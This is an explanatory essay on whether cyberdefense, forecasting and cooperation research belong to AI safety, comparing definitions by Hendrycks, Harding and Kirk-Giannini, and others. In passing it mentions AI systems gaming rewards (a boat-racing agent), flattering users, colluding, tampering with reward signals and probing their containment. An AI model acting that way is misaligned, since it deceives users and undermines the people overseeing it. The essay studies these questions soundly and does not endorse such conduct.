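# Whether cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research should count as AI safety work

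## How the three strands came to be listed as AI safety

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of its best-known problems concern the AI system itself, such as whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, whether an attacker can fool it, and whether its operators can tell what it is doing. An influential 2021 classification also includes systemic safety, which uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where people build and use AI. Three strands of work are now listed under systemic safety. One applies machine learning to cyberdefense, and another applies it to forecasting and institutional decisions. The third, cooperative AI, was added most recently and aims to make AI systems better at reaching and keeping mutually beneficial outcomes with people and other AI systems. None of the three tries to give a model the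 right goals, as alignment research does.

People disagree about whether the strands should count as AI safety. Critics object that the work is not specific to AI risk, that industry and governments already pay for it, and that it may draw money, people and credit away from alignment. Defenders reply that a catastrophe would result from interactions among people, institutions and machines, so safety research has to cover all of them.

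### The four-part scheme

The scheme comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda by four machine learning researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. It sorts the field's open problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

Robustness research builds models that withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or partly covered. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, such as a hidden flaw that makes a facial recognition lock open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Alignment research deals with the goals that models pursue. In one boat-racing game, a program trained to maximize its score learned to go the wrong way, catch fire and ram other boats because that earned more points than finishing the race. Systemic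 safety research deals with the environment in which a model operates, for example by developing software that detects intruders on the model's network.

This last area was new. Earlier agendas, among them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, had focused on the system's behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they were broadening the scope to include the context in which people deploy the system. They compared the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but together they stop more hazards than any one does alone.

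Hendrycks and colleagues at first called systemic safety "external safety" and described alignment as "steering ML systems". By the last revision of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in June 2022, they described alignment in the abstract as reducing "inherent model hazards" and systemic safety as reducing "systemic hazards".

### Inherent and systemic hazards

Both terms come from safety engineering, where a hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explained them in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* with the example of a chemical plant. The plant's dangerous materials are an inherent hazard because they are part of the plant itself. Poor management and a weak safety culture are systemic hazards because they lie in the broader sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organizations, rules and incentives around it. In AI,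 a model with a wrong goal is an inherent hazard, and a badly secured server from which a thief could copy the model is a systemic one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then tied the four areas to a standard formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. A plant's owners can lower the risk from a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard inherent in the model. Systemic safety has no term of its own and can lower all three, so it differs from the other areas in where the danger is rather than in how the research reduces it.

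Systemic safety therefore has a loose boundary. The 2021 agenda illustrates its categories with a wet floor. A warning sign is monitoring, the sturdiness of a young person who slips is robustness, and a fan that dries the floor is systemic safety. But the fan works whatever made the floor wet, just as systemic safety work can reduce hazards that AI didn't cause. Much of the disagreement over the three strands is about whether that affects their status as AI safety work.

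### What each strand consists of

Hendrycks and colleagues listed computer security for two reasons. Machine learning systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into that software may gain control of the system or get hold of a model too dangerous to circulate. Machine learning could also make attackers more capable. Hacking takes specialized skill, but a model with extra training in hacking could let many more people attack power grids and other infrastructure.

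In 2021 they called the severity of that second risk speculative, but it is much less so now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that the discovery of real-world vulnerabilities in some critical software rose by more than 1000 percent when new models arrived.

The 2021 agenda called for defensive research. Models could detect intruders and impersonators, recognize disguised malicious code, and notice when a program sends data it shouldn't. They could also forecast the next phase of an attack, and researchers could score these warnings by how early they come and how often they are right. Models could search code for vulnerabilities and, as their programming improved, write the patches. An early version of the agenda included finding flaws by generating unexpected inputs to programs, which helps attackers as well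 as defenders. A later version left this out, but defensive research is still hard to separate from offensive research because attackers can also use tools that find vulnerabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues began their case for forecasting with the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls with nuclear weapons, even though the technology was dependable. They argued that a reliable AI system would likewise be unsafe in the hands of an institution that makes bad decisions, so they proposed two kinds of tool for political leaders and military command centers.

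A forecasting system would assign probabilities to geopolitical, epidemiological or industrial events over the coming months or years. Researchers could test it by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking what odds it assigned. An advisory system, whose task is less well defined, would suggest questions that a leader had not thought to ask, retrieve comparable situations, supply base rates (how often events of that kind happen) and point out trade-offs.

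The agenda describes this approach as speculative and warns that leaders could rely on such tools too heavily or take bigger risks because they had them. The Cold War comparison shows that poor decisions can make a reliable technology dangerous, but it does not show that better forecasts would have prevented the close calls, some of which left leaders little time to consult anything.

Cooperation had no section of its own in 2021, only a one-sentence remark that using machine learning to help facilitate it "may emerge as a research area". The remark cited *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and others, and appeared next to a similar one about auditing tools for regulators.

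Cooperation research became a full strand in 2022, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which Hendrycks co-wrote. (X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of an outcome that permanently curtails humanity's potential.) The post defines the strand as reducing the number and severity of cooperation failures, including those where AI systems and people are stuck in an arrangement that is bad for everyone and that no party can escape on its own. Researchers might give AI agents a disposition to help strangers and return favors, or build reputation systems through which agents learn whom to trust. The post excludes routine communication between people and robots.

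Part of the hope was that many cooperating AI systems could restrain one that sought power. Hendrycks added the condition that the group must be stronger than the system it restrains. He also recognized that systems can use their skill at cooperating to collude, and recommended dispositions that support cooperation without helping collusion. One is willingness to help strangers, since collusion depends on a closed group and usually on secrecy.

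In the 2021 sentence, machine learning is a tool for facilitating cooperation, whereas the 2022 strand is largely about how AI systems themselves behave. Cooperative AI is therefore a slightly odd fit for a category of dangers outside the model. In some respects it is closer to alignment than cyberdefense or forecasting is, and the post calls it the strand of systemic safety "most targeted" at existential risk from AI.

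### Writing for the machine learning community

The agenda deliberately makes little explicit mention of existential risk. In a commentary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had written for machine learning researchers at large. He thought that the open problems needed thousands of people and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. In his view, agendas devoted only to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would attract far fewer people. The agenda therefore avoids the term AGI and hints at existential risk or refers to "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks expected interesting problems and professional prestige to win researchers over more readily than philosophical argument.

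Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but they covered only experimental machine learning because they expected technical readers. Their systemic safety category therefore includes tasks such as intrusion detection but not, for example, drafting treaties, even though a treaty may do more to reduce a systemic hazard than any model can.

The commentary in the Alignment Newsletter gives some support to the view that the three strands were included because they were good for recruitment. It also gives some evidence against that view, since Hendrycks connects every problem on the list to existential risk. He argues that weak security could let advanced models spread, which he thinks might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, and that better advice could keep leaders from governing advanced AI by gut reaction in a crisis. Part of his argument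 for cybersecurity is addressed to readers who already believe that AI governance is valuable and that global turbulence makes terrible outcomes more likely. Someone who expects the main danger to come from a model's own goals has less reason to accept that part.

### How the category stretched

The "systemic safety" heading was broad from early on. The 2022 post introduces its section on the topic as about "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism is the view that people should give heavy weight to the long-run future when deciding what to do now. Hendrycks adds only afterwards that the strands also improve background conditions that bear on existential risk from AI. Longtermist and EA goals include a great deal of work that nobody would call AI safety.

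The three strands shared a heading in 2022, but they no longer do in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Center for AI Safety's textbook by the center's director, Hendrycks. The book's section on *Systemic Safety* covers the use of AI against cyberattacks, AI-fueled pandemics and disinformation, the last two of which are additions. In the printed edition of 2025, it takes up about two pages at the end of a chapter on single-agent safety. Forecasting appears only in a review question, and cooperation is covered in a chapter on collective action problems, between game theory and conflict.

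The idea also changed between the 2021 agenda and the textbook. The agenda set out to reduce hazards that might "decisively cause ML systems to fail or be misdirected", which are dangers to the AI system from its surroundings. An engineered pandemic hardly fits that description. The textbook lists it because AI might help someone cause one, which is a danger to the world from AI. The concern in 2021 about AI-assisted attacks on power grids was already of this second kind, but the textbook makes this kind the main one.

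Others have since taken up the later version. In a section on "societal readiness", Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI to harden society's defenses against AI-enabled harm. Its examples include rapidly patching critical infrastructure and searching wastewater for genetic fragments whose numbers are growing exponentially, an early sign of an outbreak.

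The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further by making "societal resilience" a fourth pillar of AI safety research, beside risk assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues argue that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Their priorities include cyber tools that favor defenders and the screening of commercial DNA orders. Hendrycks was one of the contributors, so the endorsement is not wholly independent, but the breadth of the group suggests that many researchers now consider defensive uses of AI to be well within the field.

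### Belonging, priority and funding

Being on such a list settles less than it may seem to, because people in this dispute tend to conflate whether the work belongs to the field of AI safety, whether it deserves priority over other work, and whether money meant for AI safety should pay for it.

Whether a strand counts as AI safety depends on how the field is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues defined it broadly as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks, and the three strands fit that definition fairly easily. A strand's priority depends instead on what one more researcher would achieve. Robustness against attackers, for example, clearly belongs in the four-part scheme, but the area is crowded, so a newcomer might do more good elsewhere. Similarly, screening DNA orders could be an excellent use of a biologist's time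 even if AI safety is defined in a way that excludes it.

Funding decisions also depend on who else would pay. A foundation might accept that cyberdefense is important AI safety work and still leave it to banks and defense ministries that have their own reasons to fund it. Or it might fund work outside the field because that work lowers the same risk for less money.

Some of the objections concern whether the research belongs to AI safety, and others concern how much funding or priority it should get. Among the criticisms of cyberdefense that Hendrycks recorded in 2022, one is that funders should explore the area before making large commitments, which is advice about money. Another is that better security in general "isn't useful" even if particular models need protection. If correct, that would count against giving the work priority whatever field it belonged to. Industry funding for a kind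 of research is no evidence that the research is not about safety, and showing that catastrophes have causes outside the model does not establish how much a funder should spend on those causes. The worry about displacement involves both questions. If grants and credit go to work labelled "AI safety", then deciding what counts as AI safety also redirects money, even if nobody has considered whether it should.

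## What counts as AI safety under the main definitions

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety, so whether cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research belong to the field depends partly on the definition used. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition they call the Safety Conception and reject two others, which they call the Catastrophic Conception and the Engineering Conception. The 2021 agenda has a wider definition of its own, and many people use the term narrowly, to mean only alignment or existential safety.

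Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult as experts, in addition to any effect the label has on budgets.

### Five definitions

Under the Safety Conception, a research project is AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm can be of any size, so research on a biased hiring program and research on a large-scale cyberattack both count. An AI system may cause the harm by itself, or a person may cause it with the system's help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this broad definition is not trivial, because it excludes research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, research on justice for those whom AI has harmed, and work on how AI could help people flourish, for example through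 new forms of political representation.

Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety "exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems". Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this idea in how organizations describe themselves. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced.

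The Engineering Conception counts research as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to lower the total risk. Testing an image classifier on distorted pictures would count, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that highly capable agents would tend to accumulate resources, whatever their goals, would not, because it doesn't use engineering methods.

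The broad 2021 definition from Hendrycks and colleagues covers machine learning research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". It is wider than the Safety Conception because a technology can become more beneficial without becoming less harmful, but narrower in that only machine learning research qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as an example of the Catastrophic Conception, reading "long-tail risks" as roughly "catastrophic risks". But the definition only emphasizes these risks, so research that doesn't address them can still count. The agenda's list of problems focuses further on cases where more capable models would make things less safe or where the problem would otherwise get harder within the decade.

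The narrow use of "AI safety" has two versions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that some people use "safety" to mean alignment. Others mean existential safety, the reduction of existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wants a separate name for existential safety. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he thinks that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AIs to make fair loans are different problems, and that people will think better about both if they keep them apart.

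Alignment and existential safety overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted it to be candid is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten anyone's survival. A stolen model could threaten everyone's survival by helping a terrorist design a pandemic pathogen, even though it is doing what its user wants.

The history of the term does not show which use is correct. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older field of safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, existential risk is a recent addition, as are systemic injustice and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli call this expansion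 concept creep, a term from psychology. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague at work. They find both benefits and drawbacks in the expansion of "safety" and do not judge whether it is progress overall.

Fearnley and Habli describe changes in which harms count. Cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research instead expand the field by adding causes of harm. For example, if a human hacker cuts off a city's electricity, safety engineers have always recognized that kind of damage, but AI did not cause it.

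### Two tests for a good definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which means they ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have rather than how most researchers use the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's central research programs belong together and whether it helps people reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

One argument for the Safety Conception is that it explains what unites AI safety research programs that seem to have little in common. For example, some philosophers ask whether agents in general have reasons to seek power, while some engineers build software that flags unusual inputs. Both groups are trying to prevent harm from AI.

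They argue that the Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's core. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and the findings bear on minor harms as well as major ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking.

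Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any narrower definition would lose such connections. They also reject any wider one, because it would include research that is not aimed at preventing harm from AI, and they find it hard to see what would then unify the field. This last argument is brief, although it matters most for cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that everything on their list affects how well the adoption of machine learning turns out. That unifies the list only weakly, because research on making models faster or cheaper also affects how well adoption turns out.

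Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of AI safety on harm reduction by imagining a research community that follows each one. The Safety Conception community ranks projects, and chooses experts to advise governments, only by how much they are likely to reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception community considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the Engineering Conception community considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both restrictions would make a community less effective, because it would reject some useful projects without considering their merits. They add that work on existing systems is easier to assess, and that researchers with broader social expertise may have new ideas about catastrophic risks too. A narrow definition could also help AI companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

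The comparison nearly assumes its conclusion, because a community that ranks every project correctly by harm reduction will reduce the most harm, whatever it calls its field. Real communities have to estimate how much harm each project would reduce, and a narrower community might estimate better because its members know one problem well. Yudkowsky prefers separate names for a similar reason.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention under their definition. They say that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had the most merit. But they suspect that it does not have more merit than other work. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is fairly likely could accept their argument in principle and still worry about a field in which people with that suspicion set the priorities.

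### Seven test cases

Seven imaginary projects show how the definitions differ in practice. Three of them are cyberdefense:

- a model that detects intruders on a hospital's network, where the intruders are human criminals using ordinary tools
- measures to stop thieves from copying an AI lab's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
- a system that automatically patches software against attacks by AI

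Two are forecasting projects. One model forecasts elections, and the other forecasts when AI systems will gain dangerous capabilities. The remaining two are cooperation projects. In one, researchers train AI agents to bargain for their owners without escalating a dispute. In the other, they build an assistant that suggests compromises to human diplomats.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | 2021 definition | Narrow use |
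|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital intrusion detector | No | No | No | Yes, loosely | No |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | In part | Only if the work is machine learning research | Existential safety, but not alignment |
| Automatic patching against AI attackers | Yes | Yes, if an attack could be catastrophic | Doubtful | Yes | Existential safety in extreme cases, but not alignment |
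| Election forecaster | No | No | No | Yes, loosely | No |
| Forecaster of dangerous AI capabilities | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes | Existential safety, but not alignment |
| Agents that bargain without escalation | Yes | Yes, if a conflict could be catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Alignment is disputed; existential safety depends on the stakes |
| AI aid for human diplomats | No | No | No | Yes, loosely | No |

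The Safety Conception is the broadest of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three definitions, but it covers only some of the work in each of cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research. It includes the patching system but not the hospital detector, the forecaster of AI capabilities but not the election forecaster, and the bargaining agents but not the aid for diplomats. The two projects in each pair may use nearly identical techniques, but they differ in whether AI is a source of the harm or only a tool for preventing it.

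If criminals break into the hospital's systems and lock the patient records, people may die, and a good detector may save them. But the harm does not come from the development or deployment of an AI system, so preventing it isn't AI safety under this definition. Research on keeping the detector from locking doctors out through false alarms would count, because the detector itself would cause that harm. This result seems odd at first, but if using AI to prevent any serious harm were enough, a model that finds tumors on scans would be AI safety research too.

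Whether the detector counts as AI safety can also change while its code stays the same. It reduces harm from AI once the criminals use AI agents to break in, or if the hospital relies on a diagnostic model that an intruder could alter. A research project may therefore enter the field because of what attackers do.

The 2021 definition does cover the detector, since a hospital that adopts a good one benefits from machine learning. But almost any useful application makes adopting machine learning more beneficial in this sense, so only the emphasis on extreme risks distinguishes the detector from the tumor model. Few of the break-ins that hospitals regularly face are extreme risks for society as a whole.

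Protecting model weights is a much easier case for the Safety Conception. A thief could use a copied model to do harm, and the developers could no longer monitor or withdraw it. Most of the protection is ordinary security work, such as encryption, locked rooms and checks on staff, but it counts because the Safety Conception does not depend on method. The 2021 definition covers only machine learning research, so it includes the hospital's detector but not the locks on a lab's server room, even though secure storage for dangerous models was one of the agenda's reasons for including cyberdefense. Under the Engineering Conception, analyzing how the weights could leak looks like standard hazard analysis, while designing a new cipher does not.

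Automatic patching against AI attackers counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception because harm from AI includes harm that people do with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention large-scale cybersecurity breaches as an example of catastrophic harm from AI systems. Patches also work against attackers who don't use AI, so some of the benefit is unrelated to AI. It is unclear whether patching counts under the Engineering Conception. A safety engineer would normally study the AI system itself, but these researchers repair other software, such as a bank's payment system. Safety engineering does cover the environment around a system, but including every program that an AI might attack would greatly broaden the field.

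The two forecasters could be a single model that answers different questions. Research on improving that model would be hard to classify, because better methods would improve forecasts of both elections and AI capabilities. A defender of the election forecaster might argue that the winner will write the rules for AI, so a better forecast helps people prepare for good or bad rules. Similar arguments connect opinion polling, journalism and civics teaching to AI policy, and none of the five definitions limits how many steps such an argument can have.

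Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities bear directly on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues listed the extrapolation of future model capabilities under monitoring, which they treated separately from systemic safety. Whether these forecasts fit the Engineering Conception depends on the forecaster's method. Extrapolating from test results resembles engineers' risk analysis. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude some attempts to quantify the risk that AI will seek power from the Engineering Conception, because those attempts rest on theoretical argument.

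The bargaining agents are hardest to place under the narrow use. Suppose two shipping companies have AI agents that negotiate over access to a port. Each agent faithfully pursues its owner's interests, each threatens to block the other's ships, and both carry out their threats. If alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals it is meant to pursue, then whether training these agents to avoid escalation is alignment work depends on how many of the owners' unstated wishes count as part of those goals. The owners presumably didn't want a blockade. If the goals they meant to give their agents included avoiding one, both agents failed to pursue those goals, and the training is alignment work. Otherwise, neither agent seems misaligned, and the training addresses a different problem. This question doesn't arise under the Safety Conception, because the blockade is a harm from deployed AI systems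 either way.

The aid for diplomats might use the same techniques to find compromises, but the parties are people and their dispute is not about AI. A war that the aid helped to prevent would not have been a harm from AI. The project resembles the research on flourishing that Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude, in which AI improves some part of political life. It would have a stronger claim to count as AI safety work if the diplomats were negotiating a treaty on AI weapons, because the harm they were trying to prevent would then come from AI.

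### Motive and function

Several of these answers depend on whether "aimed at" refers to what researchers want to achieve or to what their work does. Suppose two teams build identical intrusion detectors, and one team begins its paper with the threat of AI-driven hacking while the other begins with criminal gangs. If "aimed at" refers to motive, only the first paper is AI safety research, even though the detectors are identical.

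Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this kind of sorting when they criticize the Catastrophic Conception. Experiments on today's models bear on future catastrophes only if the findings will carry over to future systems. That premise is separate from the experiments, so two papers could report similar experiments and only one might mention future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, the researchers who make the connection are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. They call this gatekeeping and expect it to make the field less effective. But if "aimed at" refers to motive, their own definition has the same defect, because a paper could qualify by including a paragraph about AI in its introduction.

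Reading "aimed at" as referring to function avoids the problem and fits much of what they say. Their ideal community ranks projects by expected contribution to reducing harm, which doesn't depend on anyone's motive. They also want funders to be open to research that isn't presented as reducing catastrophic risk.

However, the functional reading also includes the large amount of research that reduces harm from AI without anyone intending it. For example, cryptographers who had never heard of language models developed methods that now protect model weights. If such work counts as AI safety, the field loses much of the unity that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a definition to explain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also seem to rely on purpose for some of their exclusions. They say, for instance, that research on explaining decisions to the people affected may fall outside the field because it does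 not necessarily aim at reducing harm, even though some of it may reduce harm.

Under a reading between the two, work would count as AI safety if someone could give a specific, checkable argument that it will reduce some harm from AI, even if its authors never thought of that argument. The two identical detectors would then be classified the same way, and the election forecaster would not count until someone explained which harm from AI it reduces and how. This reading leaves open how much of the benefit must concern AI, which matters for tools that work equally well against human and AI attackers.

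### AI safety and AI security

Some researchers would put part of cyberdefense in a separate field called AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes separating AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intentional. It defines AI safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", keeping the system available and its information confidential and unaltered.

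Lin and colleagues use the example of sending a message to show that accidents and attacks require different tools. If noise on the line might garble the message, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the recipient recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can change the text and compute a new one. Stopping a forger requires a code that also depends on a secret key known only to the sender and recipient. Lin and colleagues hope that separate terms for the two problems would help researchers, funders and regulators choose the right tools. They contrast their proposal with the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which uses "safety" broadly enough to include preventing malicious use.

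Lin and colleagues accept that AI safety and AI security depend on each other. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that accepts inputs too readily is easier to attack. Their proposal still moves the protection of model weights out of AI safety, because theft is deliberate.

Both definitions apply less clearly to the rest of cyberdefense because they describe properties of an AI system. The hospital detector protects an ordinary computer network, and the patching system protects ordinary software unless that software runs a model. On these definitions, both projects are cybersecurity that uses AI as a tool. But *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that the scope of safety depends on how one defines the system. If the system is the whole hospital, including its diagnostic models, then the detector does help protect an AI system.

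Dividing the fields by intent also works poorly when the attacker is an AI. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety because nobody intended them. But a model with a wrong goal might search for weaknesses in the computers that contain it, much as a human intruder would. Defenders would then need the equivalent of a secret key, even though the wrong goal was an accident. Under the Safety Conception, the division doesn't affect what belongs in the field, because harm from a stolen or escaped model is harm from AI whether or not anyone intended it.

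### How researchers have applied the term

Literature reviews give some evidence of how people use "AI safety" in practice, although each review has to choose a definition before counting papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected to a stage in an AI system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117.

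Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then read the titles and abstracts, and afterwards the full texts, and kept 383 papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers whose findings applied only to one particular domain. They sorted the rest into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers in data
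2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification, where developers misunderstand what the system is for or what it needs
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals do not match human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, where conditions change after training
8. undesirable behavior, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward signal

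The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) also reports that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk.

The review is good evidence against the narrow use as a description of published research, since most of these papers would not count as AI safety if the term meant only existential safety. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, though, because the search favored some topics. For example, a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, whose authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The review also omits online forums and most preprints, where people concerned with existential risk publish much of their work.

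It provides even less evidence about the three strands. The safety-related search words did not include "security", "forecast" or "cooperation", so the search found papers on those subjects only if they contained one of the other words. The rule against findings for a single domain would probably have excluded the hospital detector. The rule about stated motivation sorts papers by how their authors present them, the practice that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize. Some related work was still included. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention experiments on cooperation among learning agents and research on safety in the broader context of deployment, which they put in the category of lack of control enforcement.

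A follow-up paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), added 1,397 papers from 35 labs and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. Its sources included the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Forecasting Research Institute, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh evidently expected to find AI safety papers at organizations devoted to cooperation and forecasting. However, they kept the earlier rules and again excluded work on a single domain, giving safe AI for electrical grids as an example.

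Other counts also depend heavily on the definition of AI safety. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on AI safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety and another 609 as a mixture of safety and ethics.

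Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, mostly the same ones as in the 2025 review, over the same six years. Silva deliberately used a narrower definition, taken from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. Silva classed general work on reliability separately, so most papers on noisy data, the largest group in the 2025 review, would not count as safety. This left 2,182 safety papers. After comparing this with Roytburg and Miller's broader category, Silva called the scope of safety a "definitional choice".

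Silva's list of topics roughly shows where the three strands stand under such a definition. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their flaws) and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Multi-agent safety, the nearest topic to cooperative AI, has 19 papers, and strategy and forecasting has 6. The list has no topic for the use of machine learning in cyberdefense. The count probably misses relevant work, because it did not cover the conferences on computer security and multi-agent systems. A low count also does not mean that a topic is marginal to the definition. Silva found only 28 papers on control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, although the companies' frameworks were written partly to address such dangers.

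## The objection that the work is not specific to AI risk

One objection to the three strands is that they mostly deal with dangers AI did not create. Criminals broke into computers, governments misjudged their rivals and business partners fell out long before capable AI systems existed. On this view, research on those problems belongs to computer security, political science or economics, even if it uses machine learning.

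### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangers that a safety field addresses determine which research belongs to it.
2. Most research on cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation addresses dangers that would exist without AI.
3. Most of this research therefore belongs to other fields.

Other safety fields support the premise about boundaries. Engineers who study plane crashes and engineers who study reactor accidents both draw fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, but they work in different fields because they want to prevent different accidents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception similarly defines AI safety by the harms that come from AI systems.

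The premise about dangers that would exist without AI is harder to judge, because AI can enlarge a danger that it did not create. It helps to treat specificity as a proportion:

Specificity = (harm prevented that would not have happened without AI) ÷ (all harm prevented)

Suppose a detector stops 100 break-ins a year, and 20 of them would not have happened without AI agents. Its specificity to AI risk is 20 percent. If AI agents then attempt 300 more break-ins and the detector stops those too, its specificity rises to 80 percent (320 of 400), although nobody has changed its code.

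A project can be important even if only a small proportion of the harm it prevents involves AI. If the detector stops 100 break-ins and 20 of them are AI-enabled, it prevents more AI-enabled break-ins than a tool that stops only five, all of them AI-enabled. The proportion is relevant to which field the detector belongs to, but a funder who wants to reduce harm from AI should care about how many AI-enabled break-ins it stops.

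The objection is hardest to answer when the critic grants that some security work is necessary. Hendrycks recorded a criticism of this kind in the 2022 post, in response to his case for general cyberdefense. He argued that cyberattacks could disable power grids and other infrastructure, and that the turmoil could lead to conflict between great powers. Those countries would look for devastating new weapons, which would make weaponized or power-seeking AI more likely. The critic replies that if nuclear weapons aren't much of an existential risk, a third world war probably isn't one either. The critic accepts that developers may need to protect particular models, but says better security in general "isn't useful".

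The comparison with nuclear weapons partly fails, because Hendrycks is worried about what countries would build during a conflict as well as about the fighting. But the chain has four steps, and if each had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance. If general cyberdefense is connected to AI because it helps prevent war between great powers, then trade agreements and diplomacy, which also make such a war less likely, are connected in the same way, and few people would call them AI safety work.

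Hendrycks recorded another criticism, which would apply even to protecting particular models from theft. Some critics expect advanced systems to be about equally safe or dangerous whoever holds them, in which case preventing theft would not reduce the danger. That is plausible if the main danger is a model's own goals. It is much less plausible for a model that would help a terrorist if asked, since a developer can refuse the terrorist access and a thief may not.

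### Three roles for AI

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "AI for cyberdefense", which could describe work that protects AI, defends against it or only uses it as a tool.

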